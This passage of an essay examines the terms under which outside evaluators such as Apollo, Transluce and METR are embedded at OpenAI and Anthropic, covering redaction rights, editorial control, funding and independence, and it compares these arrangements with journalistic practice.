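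- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has editorial control over its report, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. But OpenAI approves the staff it sends and may request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will say publicly which requests for access OpenAI refused. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

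In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's September promise to give evaluators employee-level access. Transluce itself describes its access as "not comparable" to that of an employee, which supports this criticism.

One of Apollo's terms would badly hamper anyone reporting on lab culture. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If a researcher told an evaluator over lunch that colleagues were afraid to object to a launch, the evaluator could not publish this without OpenAI's confirmation or separate proof. For this kind of evidence, the rule is close to quote approval, but Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which a reporter bound by quote approval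 might not be free to do.

### How the terms have worked so far

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The evaluators could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check METR's reasoning.

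METR wrote that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, which sounds much broader than the narrow categories announced three weeks earlier. METR may have done some of the work under older terms. It was still allowed to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Few reporters give readers such a complete account of what a company withheld.

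The access also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in August Anthropic publicly reported a large speedup in its research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version that METR read, the company put its central estimate just below two and added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

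Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its best estimate, and in its private report the company judged that estimate more likely to be too high than too low. But the public wording made the company sound surer than it was. A visiting journalist would have had little chance of catching this, and a source who leaked the private report would have risked their job.

An earlier METR project shows how an evaluator can soften its work even when nobody has a veto. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared internal models and information about how they used them. No participating company could block the report, but any could withdraw without the public finding out, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left.

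METR also admitted, to its credit, that its need for good working relationships with the companies influenced its decisions, including how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither "solidly defensible" nor especially relevant. Leaving out a shaky claim is usually good practice, and Farrow did the same after listening to Altman. But METR's explanation closely resembles the fear of losing access that researchers have found among business journalists.

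Personal ties can have a similar effect. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concluded that it is not. He quoted METR's acknowledgment that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some lab staff. He argued that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. He also objected that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR.

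Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced that it had given up any veto, so the terms address part of his complaint. They do less to prevent Anthropic from revoking the evaluators' access. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners at will. METR's freedom to characterize redactions gives it some protection, since readers would notice if a critical evaluator suddenly lost access.

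Evaluators also differ in who pays them. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the lab, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. In its announcement, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better. A paid evaluator can still be honest, but a reader should want to see it publish something its client dislikes.

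The labs did not offer all of these freedoms easily. Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the negotiations who said both labs had sought significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets. One measure under discussion was having lab employees watch the evaluators work, as a chaperone accompanies a journalist. Two days after the story appeared, Anthropic announced its terms with METR. It was also presenting its safety measures to investors that week, ahead of its stock offering, so it had a good commercial reason to look open.

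Charnock and colleagues recommend that labs get only a narrow right to redact sensitive information and that evaluators keep editorial control. They also want evaluators to tell readers whether any redaction significantly affects the conclusions. Reporters could be similarly open without a contract by telling readers which interviews a lab refused and who sat in on the others. Lewis-Kraus did some of this when he described how little of Anthropic's building he could visit.
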